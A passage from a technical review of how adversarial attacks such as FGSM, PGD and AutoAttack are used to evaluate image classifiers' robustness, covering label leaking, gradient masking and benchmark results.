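Clipping keeps each pixel within the valid range and within ε of its original value, and each step needs one gradient computation. Kurakin and colleagues set α to one brightness level and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 20 steps at ε = 16. A pixel that always moves in the same direction reaches the limit after 16 steps, so the other four allow for some changes of direction.

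A two-pixel example shows why changes of direction matter. Let a and b be the changes to the two pixels as fractions of ε, so both lie between −1 and 1, and suppose a two-class network has the margin

$$M(a,b)=1-0.8a-0.2b+0.6ab$$

The network misclassifies the image when the margin M is negative. At the original image, where a = b = 0, raising either pixel lowers the margin, so FGSM moves to a = b = 1. The margin there is 0.6, so the attack fails. A smaller step in the same direction also fails, because the margin never falls below 0.58 along that line.

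The basic iterative method with steps of ε/4 starts in the same direction as FGSM. After two steps, at a = b = 0.5, the product term has changed the sign of the slope for the second pixel, so raising that pixel now increases the margin. The attack then lowers the second pixel and crosses the decision boundary on the seventh step. It ends at a = 1 and b = −1 with a margin of −0.2. FGSM moved the second pixel the wrong way because the slope at the start did not reflect the change to the first pixel.

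Extra steps can also find perturbations that change some pixels by less than the limit, which FGSM cannot do unless a slope is zero or clipping reduces the change. If the attack starts from a random point, it may also escape a flat region around the original image. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found harmful perturbations whose dot product with the original gradient was negative. At first order, these perturbations should have lowered the loss, so an attack that relies only on the original gradient would never produce them.

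Extra steps don't strengthen the attack if the signs of the gradient stay the same throughout the perturbation budget. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026), FGSM and PGD gave identical results for logistic regression, as the theory predicts, and nearly identical results for a small neural network, with success rates of 18.58% and 18.64% at the largest strength tested. Mądry and colleagues also observed that FGSM and PGD often find similar examples when the budget is small.

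### One and twenty steps on ImageNet

The difference between FGSM and stronger attacks can be decisive for a large classifier at a large budget. Kurakin and colleagues attacked an ordinary Inception v3 at ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale, using 1,000 random ImageNet images. They measured top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's first choice was wrong, and top-5 error, the share for which the correct class was not among its five highest-scoring classes.

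| Attack | Gradient computations per image | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 65% | 46% |
| Basic iterative method | 20 | 78% | 76% |
| Iterative least-likely-class method | 20 | 100% | 94% |

These rates include images the network misclassified without an attack, about a fifth of the full test set. Testing with FGSM alone would have suggested that the network might be robust on up to 35% of images, but its robust accuracy was about zero. The results were similar for three other networks in the study, including the larger Inception v4. Across all four, top-1 error was 62–70% under FGSM, 73–79% under the basic iterative method and at least 99% under the iterative least-likely-class method.

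Both iterative methods took 20 steps, so the difference between 78% and 100% must come from their objectives. Kurakin and colleagues did not explain it, but one likely cause is that the gradient of the usual loss vanishes when the network is very confident. The targeted attack instead lowers the loss for a wrong class t, whose gradient is

$$\nabla_x(-\log p_t)=\sum_i p_i\,\nabla_x(z_i-z_t)$$

When the probability of the correct class y is close to 1, this gradient is approximately $\nabla_x(z_y-z_t)$, which does not vanish. Under the basic iterative method, the top-1 and top-5 errors differ by only two percentage points, so the correct class nearly always either stayed in first place or dropped out of the top five. This fits the explanation that the attack hardly changed the images with vanishing gradients.

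### Accuracy that rises with the budget

Robust accuracy can never rise as ε grows, because every perturbation allowed at a small budget is also allowed at a larger one. Accuracy under a particular attack can rise, however. The one-step least-likely-class attack left the ordinary Inception v3 with 27.2% accuracy at ε = 8 but 29.5% at ε = 16. On the 50,000 test images, this is a gain of about 1,150 correct labels, which is too large to be sampling error. A deeper version of the network followed the same pattern, with 33.5%, 30.0%, 30.0% and 31.6% accuracy at ε = 2, 4, 8 and 16. The longer step must have overshot perturbations that worked at a smaller size. The same happens in the two-pixel example, where the margin falls to 0.58 along the FGSM direction and then rises to 0.6.

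This rise did not occur under ordinary FGSM, which steps away from the correct class. On another ordinary Inception v3 in the study, accuracy under FGSM fell steadily but slowly as ε increased, from 40.7% at ε = 2 to 39.0%, 37.9% and 36.7%. The same kind of network had almost no robust accuracy at ε = 16, so a steady fall does not show that the attack is close to the worst case.

If measured accuracy rises as the perturbation budget grows, a tester can correct the curve by counting an image as a failure at every budget above the smallest one that fooled the network. This requires no new attacks, and the resulting upper limit on accuracy under the strongest possible attack is never looser than the original.

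Very large budgets provide another check on reported accuracy. At ε = 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey square. The classifier gives that square a single label, so its robust accuracy cannot exceed the share of images in the most common class. Mądry and colleagues point out that Shaham, Yamada and Negahban reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing only with FGSM. They conclude that evaluations with FGSM alone "are not fully reliable".

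### PGD with random starts

PGD, as Mądry and colleagues used it, starts at a random point in the permitted region around the original image and then takes the same steps as the basic iterative method. The projection step returns the image to that region, which means clipping each pixel when the limit is a maximum norm. The tester can repeat the attack from several starting points and count the image as a failure if any run succeeds, though each run requires the full computation.

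Mądry and colleagues trained networks against PGD and then attacked them with different numbers of steps and starts. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on the 0–1 scale for MNIST and 8 on the 0–255 scale for CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Attack | Gradient computations per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 0 | 98.8% |
| MNIST | FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| MNIST | PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| MNIST | PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
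| MNIST | PGD, 40 steps from 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| MNIST | PGD, 100 steps from 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 0 | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 1 | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 45.8% |

On MNIST, FGSM caused fewer than half of the errors that the most computationally intensive attack caused. With ordinary training, the same architecture's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under FGSM. A single step is thus often enough to reveal that a network is fragile, but accuracy under FGSM can seriously overstate the robustness of a network that resists it.

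To test whether PGD was missing perturbations with much higher loss, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The perturbations it found were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, and so a network that resisted PGD would resist all such attacks.

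The conjecture held up fairly well for their own networks. AutoAttack later reduced the accuracy of the released CIFAR-10 network to 44.04% and that of the MNIST network to 88.50%. The conjecture was much less accurate for other defences, where PGD with a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss sometimes missed most of the errors.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that testers would not have to tune an attack for each defence, since poor tuning often inflates the measured accuracy. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as a failure if any of them succeeds.

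| Attack | Method | Maximum work per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | PGD with automatic step sizes | 100 gradient steps |
| Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss | The same search, aimed at each of nine wrong classes in turn | 900 gradient steps |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong classes | 900 gradient steps |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and keeps those that help | 5,000 queries, no gradients |

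The total is about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries, compared with a single gradient for FGSM. A FAB step takes longer than a PGD step. The average work per image is lower for fragile networks, because a tester can stop attacking an image as soon as one attack succeeds.

Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at fixed points, the first after 22 of the 100 steps. It halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since then. Across 43 networks, Auto-PGD lowered average accuracy by 0.8 points with cross-entropy and 1.9 points with DLR, compared with the best fixed-step version of PGD. Switching from cross-entropy to DLR had a larger effect than adapting the step size.

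Targeting several classes also makes the attack stronger. On one CIFAR-10 network, untargeted Auto-PGD with DLR reduced accuracy to 48.41%, while the targeted version reduced it to 35.93%. The targeted version was stronger in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet.

The benefit of combining different kinds of attack is clearest for a defence whose activation function keeps only the largest outputs in each layer. The network's accuracy was 79.28% without an attack. FAB did not lower it, but the two versions of Auto-PGD lowered it to 39.99% and 32.34%. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowered it to 20.44%, and the four attacks together to 18.50%. Later tests with more restarts lowered it to 7.40%.

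Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. For all but one, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The exception was a network trained with LLR, which had a robust accuracy of 52.84% under AutoAttack and 52.81% in the original evaluation. The original evaluation used a version of PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, or 36,000 gradient steps per image.

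AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on a network's accuracy under attack, and developers may tune a defence to resist its fixed settings. Croce and colleagues therefore also accept results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design for a particular defence. On RobustBench, such attacks have lowered one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10% and another's from 71.28% to 64.20%.

### Leading results and CLIP models

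In April 2026, the highest-ranked CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, trained with 300 million synthetic images, had an accuracy of 93.68% without an attack and 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' network had accuracies of 87.14% and 44.04%, and the ordinary network had 94.78% and 0.0%. The leading CIFAR-100 network on RobustBench had 75.22% and 42.67%. The leaderboard may no longer include all the best methods, since *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models for this budget, none from after 2024.

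Training on much larger datasets has not by itself made classifiers robust. CLIP, for example, learned to match images with text descriptions and can classify images without further training on their classes. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), its average accuracy on 14 datasets was 62.03% without an attack and 0.05% under AutoAttack with a budget of one brightness level. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack of 0.00% for CLIP and between 28.58% and 46.19% for adversarially fine-tuned versions.

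Defences for CLIP still need testing with more than one kind of attack. *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025) reports that CLIP's ImageNet accuracy under PGD was 1.1% without a defence and 50.0% with the paper's own defence, COLA. Accuracy with COLA was 42.3% under an attack that uses Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, so the PGD figure overstated COLA's robustness by at least 7.7 points.

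### Whether FGSM ranks models correctly

Croce and Hein's results show that even evaluations with stronger attacks than FGSM can overstate some models' robustness more than others', which makes them unreliable for comparing models. One defence, adversarial interpolation training, had a reported robust accuracy of 68.7%, compared with 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 36.45%, lower than the 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network.

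The largest recent comparison is in *Beyond Accuracy*, which tested 326 ImageNet models. It divides each model's accuracy under FGSM and under 10-step PGD by its accuracy on clean images, and combines the two ratios in a geometric mean. The rank correlation between this score and the equivalent AutoAttack score was 0.64. The averages for groups of models show where the two scores disagree:

| Group of models | FGSM and PGD score | AutoAttack score |
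|---|---|---|
| Supervised models with their usual training | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| The same architectures with a 600-epoch training recipe | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Adversarially trained models | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Vision-language models, including CLIP | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Transformers trained on the standard ImageNet set | 0.21 | 0.09 |

The long training recipe seems almost as effective as adversarial training when scored with FGSM and PGD, but it barely helps when scored with AutoAttack. The FGSM and PGD score is probably high because these weaker attacks rely on misleading gradients, though the study did not test this.

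The adversarially trained models score higher under AutoAttack than under the supposedly weaker attacks, which should hardly ever happen if every attack has the same budget. The study used ε = 8/255 for FGSM and PGD, whereas RobustBench uses 4/255 for ImageNet. The study's formula for PGD also takes ten steps of the full ε without a projection, so the total change could exceed 8/255. The correlation of 0.64 may therefore partly reflect different budgets.

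*Beyond Accuracy* concludes that nearly all its findings would be the same with AutoAttack. The models' average AutoAttack score of 0.04 is a fair reason to reduce the perturbation budget, but not to use weaker attacks. Weaker attacks may separate fragile models by how well they mislead the attacker. The study does not report a separate correlation for FGSM, which could be higher or lower than the one for the combined score.

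Iterative attacks come much closer to AutoAttack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) used Kendall's τ to compare how the two kinds of attack ordered 500 images by difficulty. Kendall's τ compares the order of every pair and runs from −1 to 1. Within a model, τ between AutoAttack and 20-step PGD with five restarts was 0.984. However, much of any such agreement arises because some images are hard for every classifier, and a baseline that used only difficulty, without an attack, reached 0.79. The comparison also did not test whether the attacks rank models in the same order.

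PGD can be made faster without becoming much weaker. Because its steps have a fixed size, it may return to an image it has already visited and then repeat the same cycle. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) describes a version of PGD that stops when it detects such a cycle. Most of the paper's ImageNet results were within 1% of the AutoAttack figures on RobustBench.

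Attacks that give similar accuracies on some models can give different accuracies on others. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on single-step adversarial examples. Its accuracy at 8/255 was 51.31% under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack, so even 50-step PGD overstated its robustness by almost nine points.

### FGSM in a clinical security audit

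Some security audits still use FGSM despite these limitations. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) presents a benchmark in which AI agents audit models that make medical predictions. The models use tables of patient data, not images, and include logistic regression, random forests and boosted decision trees. One set diagnoses breast cancer, and the other predicts deaths in intensive care.

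Each audit produces a score out of 100. FGSM counts for 35% of the score, and resistance to membership inference, an attack meant to identify patients in the training data, counts for 25%. Calibration and a test of the distance to the decision boundary count for 20% each. A score of 80 or more receives the verdict "production", and a score below 65 receives "not recommended".

The FGSM component measures the fall in AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one:

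$$s_{\text{FGSM}}=\max(0,\;1-\Delta\text{AUROC})$$

Random forests and boosted trees have no useful input gradients, so the agent trains a logistic regression model on 30% of the training data and uses its gradients instead. It then applies the same perturbation to 100 test cases and measures the original model's AUROC on them.

The boosted trees with adversarial training score a perfect 1.0 on both datasets. Eniolade acknowledges that the models may resist the attack, or that the logistic regression may have supplied directions little better than noise. The audit does not show which explanation is correct, and the answer could change the verdict. On the breast cancer dataset, the adversarially trained model has a total score of 90.41. If a better attack reduced its FGSM component below about 0.70, the total would fall below 80 and the model would lose its "production" verdict.

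The formula also gives half credit to a perfect model that an attack reduces to guessing. The model's AUROC falls from 1.0 to 0.5, so its FGSM component is 0.5 and it earns 17.5 points for FGSM robustness, although Eniolade describes such a model as scoring near zero. The budget is also hard to interpret, because the breast cancer audit uses ε = 0.15 for every raw feature even though the features have different units and ranges. The same change can be large for one feature and negligible for another.

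Two of the three AI models in the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, completed all 18 of their audits correctly, while GPT-4o completed 11. A correct audit is one whose results match the reference calculation within a set tolerance. FGSM is simple enough for an agent to implement from a written description, but an accurate implementation misses the same weaknesses as the reference. For the logistic regression models, the attack uses gradients from the same type of model and should come close to the worst case. For the tree models, a stronger test could include an attack that needs only the model's outputs, such as Square Attack, which is part of AutoAttack.

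## How an FGSM test can leak the correct label

Robust accuracy can never exceed accuracy on clean images, but FGSM accuracy can. Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 on a mixture of clean ImageNet photographs and FGSM images, then tested it with FGSM. It labelled 76.6% of the clean photographs correctly, but 88.7% of the attacked ones at ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale. A second network, trained and tested with the least-likely-class step, behaved normally:

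| Attack used in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Least-likely-class step | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The test set has 50,000 photographs, so at ε = 8 the attack must have corrected at least 6,050 of the first network's 11,700 original mistakes. The photographs alone can hardly explain this, but FGSM also uses the correct label y, which appears in the loss J(θ, x, y). If it used only the photograph and the network, running FGSM and then the network would give an ImageNet classifier with 88.7% accuracy, ten points better than the same architecture achieved with ordinary training.

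### What counts as a leaked label

Kurakin and colleagues named the effect label leaking. They define an example's label as leaked if and only if the model correctly classifies the adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding one made without it.

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" suggests that label leaking happens because FGSM is a simple and predictable transformation. A network trained on many FGSM patterns, each paired with the label used to generate it, can learn to infer the label from the pattern.

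The controls fit this explanation. The effect vanished when the attack did not use the true label, as in the second row of the table. Other one-step attacks that use the true label also produced the effect, though less strongly. Iterative attacks did not produce it, and they wrote that this was presumably because the output of such attacks is more diverse and harder to predict. Mądry and colleagues similarly attribute the effect to the very restricted set of images that FGSM produces.

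An experiment in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* by Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) casts some doubt on diversity as the reason. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with ten-step PGD, but set every pixel of the final perturbation to +ε or −ε, as FGSM does. Accuracy under a strong PGD attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% after ordinary PGD training and 0% after FGSM training. Limiting the perturbations to ±ε therefore did not lower accuracy. However, PGD's signs may still be harder to predict than FGSM's, and the experiment measured robustness, not leaked labels.

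Kurakin and colleagues also re-examined the adversarially trained MNIST classifier from the 2014 paper and found that it had leaked labels too. The leakage was worst at ε = 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, where 79 of 10,000 labels leaked. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than the leaks prevented, which kept FGSM accuracy below clean accuracy.

The definition suggests why so little leaking occurs on MNIST. Suppose the comparison attack is FGSM with the predicted label in place of the true one. If the network classifies the clean image correctly, the two labels are the same and both attacks produce the same image, so labels can leak only from images the network originally got wrong. A good MNIST network misclassifies about one digit in a hundred, whereas the Inception v3 network misclassified more than 23 photographs in a hundred.

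### Gradients that turn against the attack

Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, concluded instead that label leaking is a natural result of adversarial training. They trained a 110-layer network for CIFAR-10 with the least-likely-class step, which creates adversarial training images without using the true labels. The network was still more accurate under FGSM at ε = 16 (95.2%) than on clean images (92.3%).

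To find the cause, they compared the input gradient at each clean image with the gradient at its FGSM counterpart. In adversarially trained networks, the correlation between the two fell faster along the FGSM direction than along random directions, and it became slightly negative for ε between about 1 and 3. When the gradients are uncorrelated, moving further in the FGSM direction no longer helps the attacker, and when they are opposed, it lowers the loss and helps the classifier.

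This evidence is weaker than it appears. Na and colleagues measured the gradients on 20-layer networks, not the 110-layer one, and averaged them over 128 random test images. If the smaller networks were as accurate as the larger one, they would misclassify only about ten of those images before the attack. Yet accuracy under attack can rise above clean accuracy only if the attack corrects such mistakes.

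Their network was also trained on adversarial examples made without true labels, but the FGSM test that gave 95.2% used them. When the test attack was the least-likely-class step, accuracy at ε = 16 was 90.7%, below the clean figure. Accuracy exceeded the clean figure only when the test attack used the true label, as Kurakin and colleagues' explanation predicts.

A network could learn to recognise FGSM patterns without training on any, probably because the least-likely-class attack produces related patterns. When a network is confident that an image belongs to class y, the least-likely-class step lowers the logit of y and raises the logit of the target class. FGSM also lowers the logit of y. Both patterns therefore carry information about y, which is usually the true class on training images.

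### A small classifier that fits both explanations

The two explanations are compatible, as a small change to the four-pixel classifier shows. Its weights are w = (2, −1, 3, −2), so their signs are s = (1, −1, 1, −1). Add two units that respond only when the image strongly matches the pattern s or its opposite:

$$z(x) = w\cdot x + 10\max(0,\,-s\cdot x-0.5) - 10\max(0,\,s\cdot x-0.5)$$

For the original image, (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5), s·x is 0.2. Both new units are off, and the score is 1.3 as before. FGSM with the correct, positive label and ε = 0.2 subtracts 0.2s from the image. The old part of the score falls to −0.3, but s·x is now −0.6, so the first new unit adds 1.0. The total is 0.7, and the classifier still predicts the correct label.

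If the attacker enters the negative label instead, the step adds 0.2s and the score becomes −2.1. The classifier then predicts the negative class, so its prediction matches whichever label the attacker entered. The same units can also correct a mistake. The image (0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.8) has a score of −0.2, which is wrong if its true class is positive, and FGSM with the true label raises the score to 5.2.

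At the first attacked image, the slopes of the score are (−8, 9, −7, 8), all opposite in sign to those at the clean image. This reversal is how the classifier recovers the label, not a competing cause. The classifier is not robust, since a smaller step of 0.17 in the same direction gives a score of −0.06 and fools it. At that step, the new units are still off.

### Testing with random labels

A test with wrong labels can distinguish a network that recovers the label from the perturbation from one that merely weakens the attack. He, Li and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, using CIFAR-10 networks trained on FGSM images until their accuracy under PGD collapsed. They gave each image a random label, took the FGSM step for that label, and checked whether the network then predicted it. If the attack were only weak, the network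 would keep predicting the image's own class, which matches a random label 10% of the time. The match rate was about 40% for a network trained with perturbations of size 8/255 and more than 90% for one trained at 16/255, where the perturbation largely overrode the image's content.

They also plotted ten attacks on a single test image, one for each possible label. Small steps reduced the probability of the label each attack used, but steps close to the full ε increased it again, as in the four-pixel example.

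Part of the network seems to specialise in this task. In the network trained at 8/255, He and colleagues removed the channel whose output varied most among the 64 in the first layer. FGSM accuracy fell from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy changed by only 0.4 points. However, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Overfitting* that removing high-variance channels greatly reduced clean accuracy in their own networks. Choosing channels by how much their output differed between clean and attacked images worked better, but every choice had some effect on clean accuracy.

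Adversarial training also weakens the attack, so label recovery cannot fully explain a network's accuracy on FGSM images after such training. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) made least-likely-class perturbations on one network and applied them to an ordinary Inception v3, which had never trained on such patterns. It misclassified 22.0% of clean images, 43.8% and 42.1% of images perturbed using two other ordinary networks, and 36.4% of images perturbed using an adversarially trained Inception v3. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the weaker attack to sharp curvature in the loss near the data, a form of gradient masking.

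The two effects probably account for different parts of the rise in FGSM accuracy. When the gradient has become useless, the attack does little damage, so accuracy can return to roughly the clean level. Accuracy can exceed that level by 12 points only if the FGSM step helps the network classify the image, and the random-label test shows that this help can come from the label. However, that test used networks trained only on attacked images at a fixed budget, while Kurakin and colleagues mixed in clean images and varied ε. The same mechanism is therefore likely, but not proven, in their Inception v3.

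Later work treats steps that backfire as a warning sign during training. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) calls the results "abnormal adversarial examples" because they conflict with the attack's objective. Training on them distorts the decision boundary further and produces more of them. Lin found that suppressing them can prevent the collapse under PGD.

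### Remedies and their costs

Kurakin and colleagues recommend replacing the true label in the attack with the label that the model predicts. This takes no extra gradient computations, and it stops the attack from supplying information that the clean image lacks. But it changes the attack only on images that the network originally got wrong. At 8/255, the network from He and colleagues had 75.9% clean accuracy and 99.3% FGSM accuracy, so it classified at least 75.2% of the images correctly both before and after the step. FGSM with predicted labels would produce the same attacked versions of those images, so it would also report at least 75.2% accuracy. The remedy would remove the suspicious excess over clean accuracy but leave the network looking almost perfectly robust, even though its accuracy under PGD was 0.1%.

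A tester who follows Inkawhich's tutorial would also miss this anomaly, because the procedure counts images the classifier originally gets wrong as errors without attacking them. The reported accuracy can therefore never exceed clean accuracy.

Adversarial training works badly with predicted labels. Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 this way, and it had 43.2% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 2, barely above the 40.7% of a network without adversarial training. Training with the least-likely-class step instead gave 72.9%.

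Testers can also use the least-likely-class step, but it may be a weaker attack than FGSM. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that FGSM did more damage than steps towards the least likely class or a random class, both on an ordinary network and on networks trained with each of the three attacks. In Kurakin and colleagues' results for ordinary ImageNet networks, the least-likely-class step did more damage than FGSM, so whether it is weaker depends on the network.

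Another label-free attack maximises the cross-entropy between the model's full set of predicted probabilities on the clean image and on the altered one. At the clean image itself, the gradient of this quantity is zero:

$$-\sum_i p_i\,\nabla_x\log p_i = -\nabla_x\sum_i p_i = 0$$

The probabilities always sum to 1, so the last gradient is zero. A one-step version therefore has to compute its gradient at a slightly different point, for example after adding a little noise.

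Iterative attacks are a more reliable remedy because they can also expose weaknesses unrelated to leaked labels. At ε = 8, an Inception v3 trained with the least-likely-class step had 74.5% accuracy under that step, while a similarly trained network had 3.0% under the iterative version. The iterative attack needs ten gradient computations per image at this ε.

He and colleagues found that PGD training with a budget of 16/255 could collapse if each step was 12/255 or larger, however many steps they used. A step that large covers most of the budget at once, much like FGSM.

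The simplest check is to compare accuracy on clean and attacked images, and treat the test as failed if accuracy is higher on the attacked ones. Kurakin and colleagues measured robustness as the ratio of attacked to clean accuracy, and wrote that a successful attack should never push it above 1. The check takes no extra computation, but it catches only severe cases. It would have missed the 79 leaked labels on MNIST and passed another of Na and colleagues' networks, which had 92.3% clean accuracy and 91.6% under FGSM at ε = 16, but 20.9% under the basic iterative method at the smaller ε = 4.

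*Gray-box Adversarial Training* describes label leaking as accuracy that rises with ε, but accuracy can also rise without a leak. In the second row of the table, the attack never uses the true label, yet accuracy rises from 72.8% at ε = 2 to 73.4% at ε = 8.

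## How models come to look robust through misleading gradients

An FGSM test can overstate a network's robustness even when no label leaks. Training or design can distort the loss near each image so that following the gradient fails to find damaging perturbations that still exist within the budget. Researchers call this gradient masking. It often appears in networks trained on single-step attacks, and much of the work on faster adversarial training has aimed to prevent it.

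### Training on single-step attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network for MNIST on an equal mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss after an FGSM step:

$$\tilde J = \tfrac12 J(\theta,x,y)+\tfrac12 J\big(\theta,\;x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_xJ(\theta,x,y)),\;y\big)$$

At ε = 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, this cut the network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Error on clean digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to an average of 0.78% with a larger network. The trained network was still overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% on the attacked digits it got wrong.

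FGSM images made with the original network's gradients caused 19.6% error on the adversarially trained network, slightly more than the 17.9% caused by images made with the trained network's own gradients. An attacker who can see a network's weights should do at least as well as one who can't, so this small gap suggests that the trained network's own gradients had become slightly less useful for attacking it than the original network's.

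The problem was much clearer on ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 on batches of 32 images, replacing half of each batch with adversarial versions. They used the least-likely-class step, which avoids label leaking, and drew a new ε of up to 16 (on the 0–255 scale) for each image, because networks trained at a single ε resisted only that ε. The table gives top-1 accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 16:

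| Attack | Ordinary training | Single-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Least-likely-class step | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| The same attack with 20 steps | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative method, 20 steps | 25.9% | 23.2% |

The adversarially trained network seemed almost as accurate against one-step attacks as on clean images. The training made almost no difference against 20-step attacks, and the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one under the basic iterative method. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, but this did not help. They suggested that robustness to such attacks might need much larger networks.

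### Two solutions to the same training problem

Tramèr and colleagues explained this result by showing that single-step training has two very different solutions. Write $x_F$ for the image that the single-step attack produces. Training lowers the average of $J(x_F)$, and a sufficiently flexible network can bring it close to zero in either of these ways:

$$\text{real robustness:}\quad J(x_F)\approx\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}J(x+\delta)\approx 0$$

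$$\text{degenerate solution:}\quad J(x_F)\ll\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}J(x+\delta)$$

In the degenerate solution, damaging images still exist within the budget, but the attack no longer finds them. This is possible because the weights affect the training loss both through how the network classifies $x_F$ and through the gradient that selects $x_F$. Tramèr and colleagues compare the outcome to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective without doing what its designers wanted.

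Training on fast gradient sign attacks can produce misleading gradients even though gradient descent does not directly optimise for them. The sign function is flat except for a jump at zero, so, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted, the weight update cannot account for how the perturbation will change with the new weights. But every update changes the next attack, and the training loss does not penalise changes that make that attack weaker.

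To find out which solution Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained Inception v3 had reached, Tramèr and colleagues compared it with an ordinary Inception v3 on 1,000 random ImageNet test images. On the ordinary network, the least-likely-class step produced on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached. On the adversarially trained network, it produced only 7%. The average cosine similarity between single-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.13 on the ordinary network and 0.02 on the adversarially trained one. Two random directions in an image of 299 × 299 colour pixels typically have a similarity of about 0.002, so 0.13 is well above chance.

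The loss near the images was steeper in the trained network than in the ordinary one, with an average gradient norm of 0.17 compared with 0.10. A flat loss, which would have made the network robust to small changes, therefore cannot explain the weak step. The reason was that the gradient no longer pointed toward where the loss was high.

### A random step before the gradient

If the distortion lies close to the image, an attacker can move away from the image before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues proposed this as R+FGSM:

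$$x'=x+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nu),\qquad x_{\text{adv}}=x'+(\varepsilon-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'}J(x',y))$$

Here ν is Gaussian noise and α is smaller than ε, so the total change stays within the budget. The attack still needs only one gradient. The experiments used α = ε/2, so a pixel ends up ε away from its original value if the random step and the gradient step have the same sign, and returns to its original value if they have opposite signs.

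A small model shows why this can help. Let $t_i$ be the change to pixel i as a fraction of ε, and suppose an image with n pixels has the margin

$$M=1+\frac4n\sum_i\varphi(t_i),\qquad \varphi(t)=\begin{cases}t & \text{if } |t|\le 0.1\\ 0.2\,\mathrm{sign}(t)-t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The network misclassifies the image when the margin M is negative. At the original image, brightening any pixel increases the margin, so FGSM darkens every pixel by ε. However, the slope reverses a tenth of the way through that change, and the margin ends at 4.2, so the attack fails. Brightening every pixel by ε would have taken the margin to −2.2 and caused an error.

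R+FGSM starts by moving each pixel up or down at random by half the budget, which takes the image past the reversal in the gradient's sign. The gradient now has the right sign, so the second half-step brightens every pixel. About half the pixels end at +ε and the rest at their original values, so the margin is about −0.6 and the attack succeeds. Two half-steps without the random start fail, because the first darkens every pixel and the second returns it to its original value.

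The trained Inception v3 behaved in a similar way. The table gives ImageNet top-1 error at ε = 16/256 for 10,000 test images, with the least-likely-class version of each attack:

| Network | One step | Random step, then one step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, trained on single steps | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
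| Inception ResNet v2, trained on single steps | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

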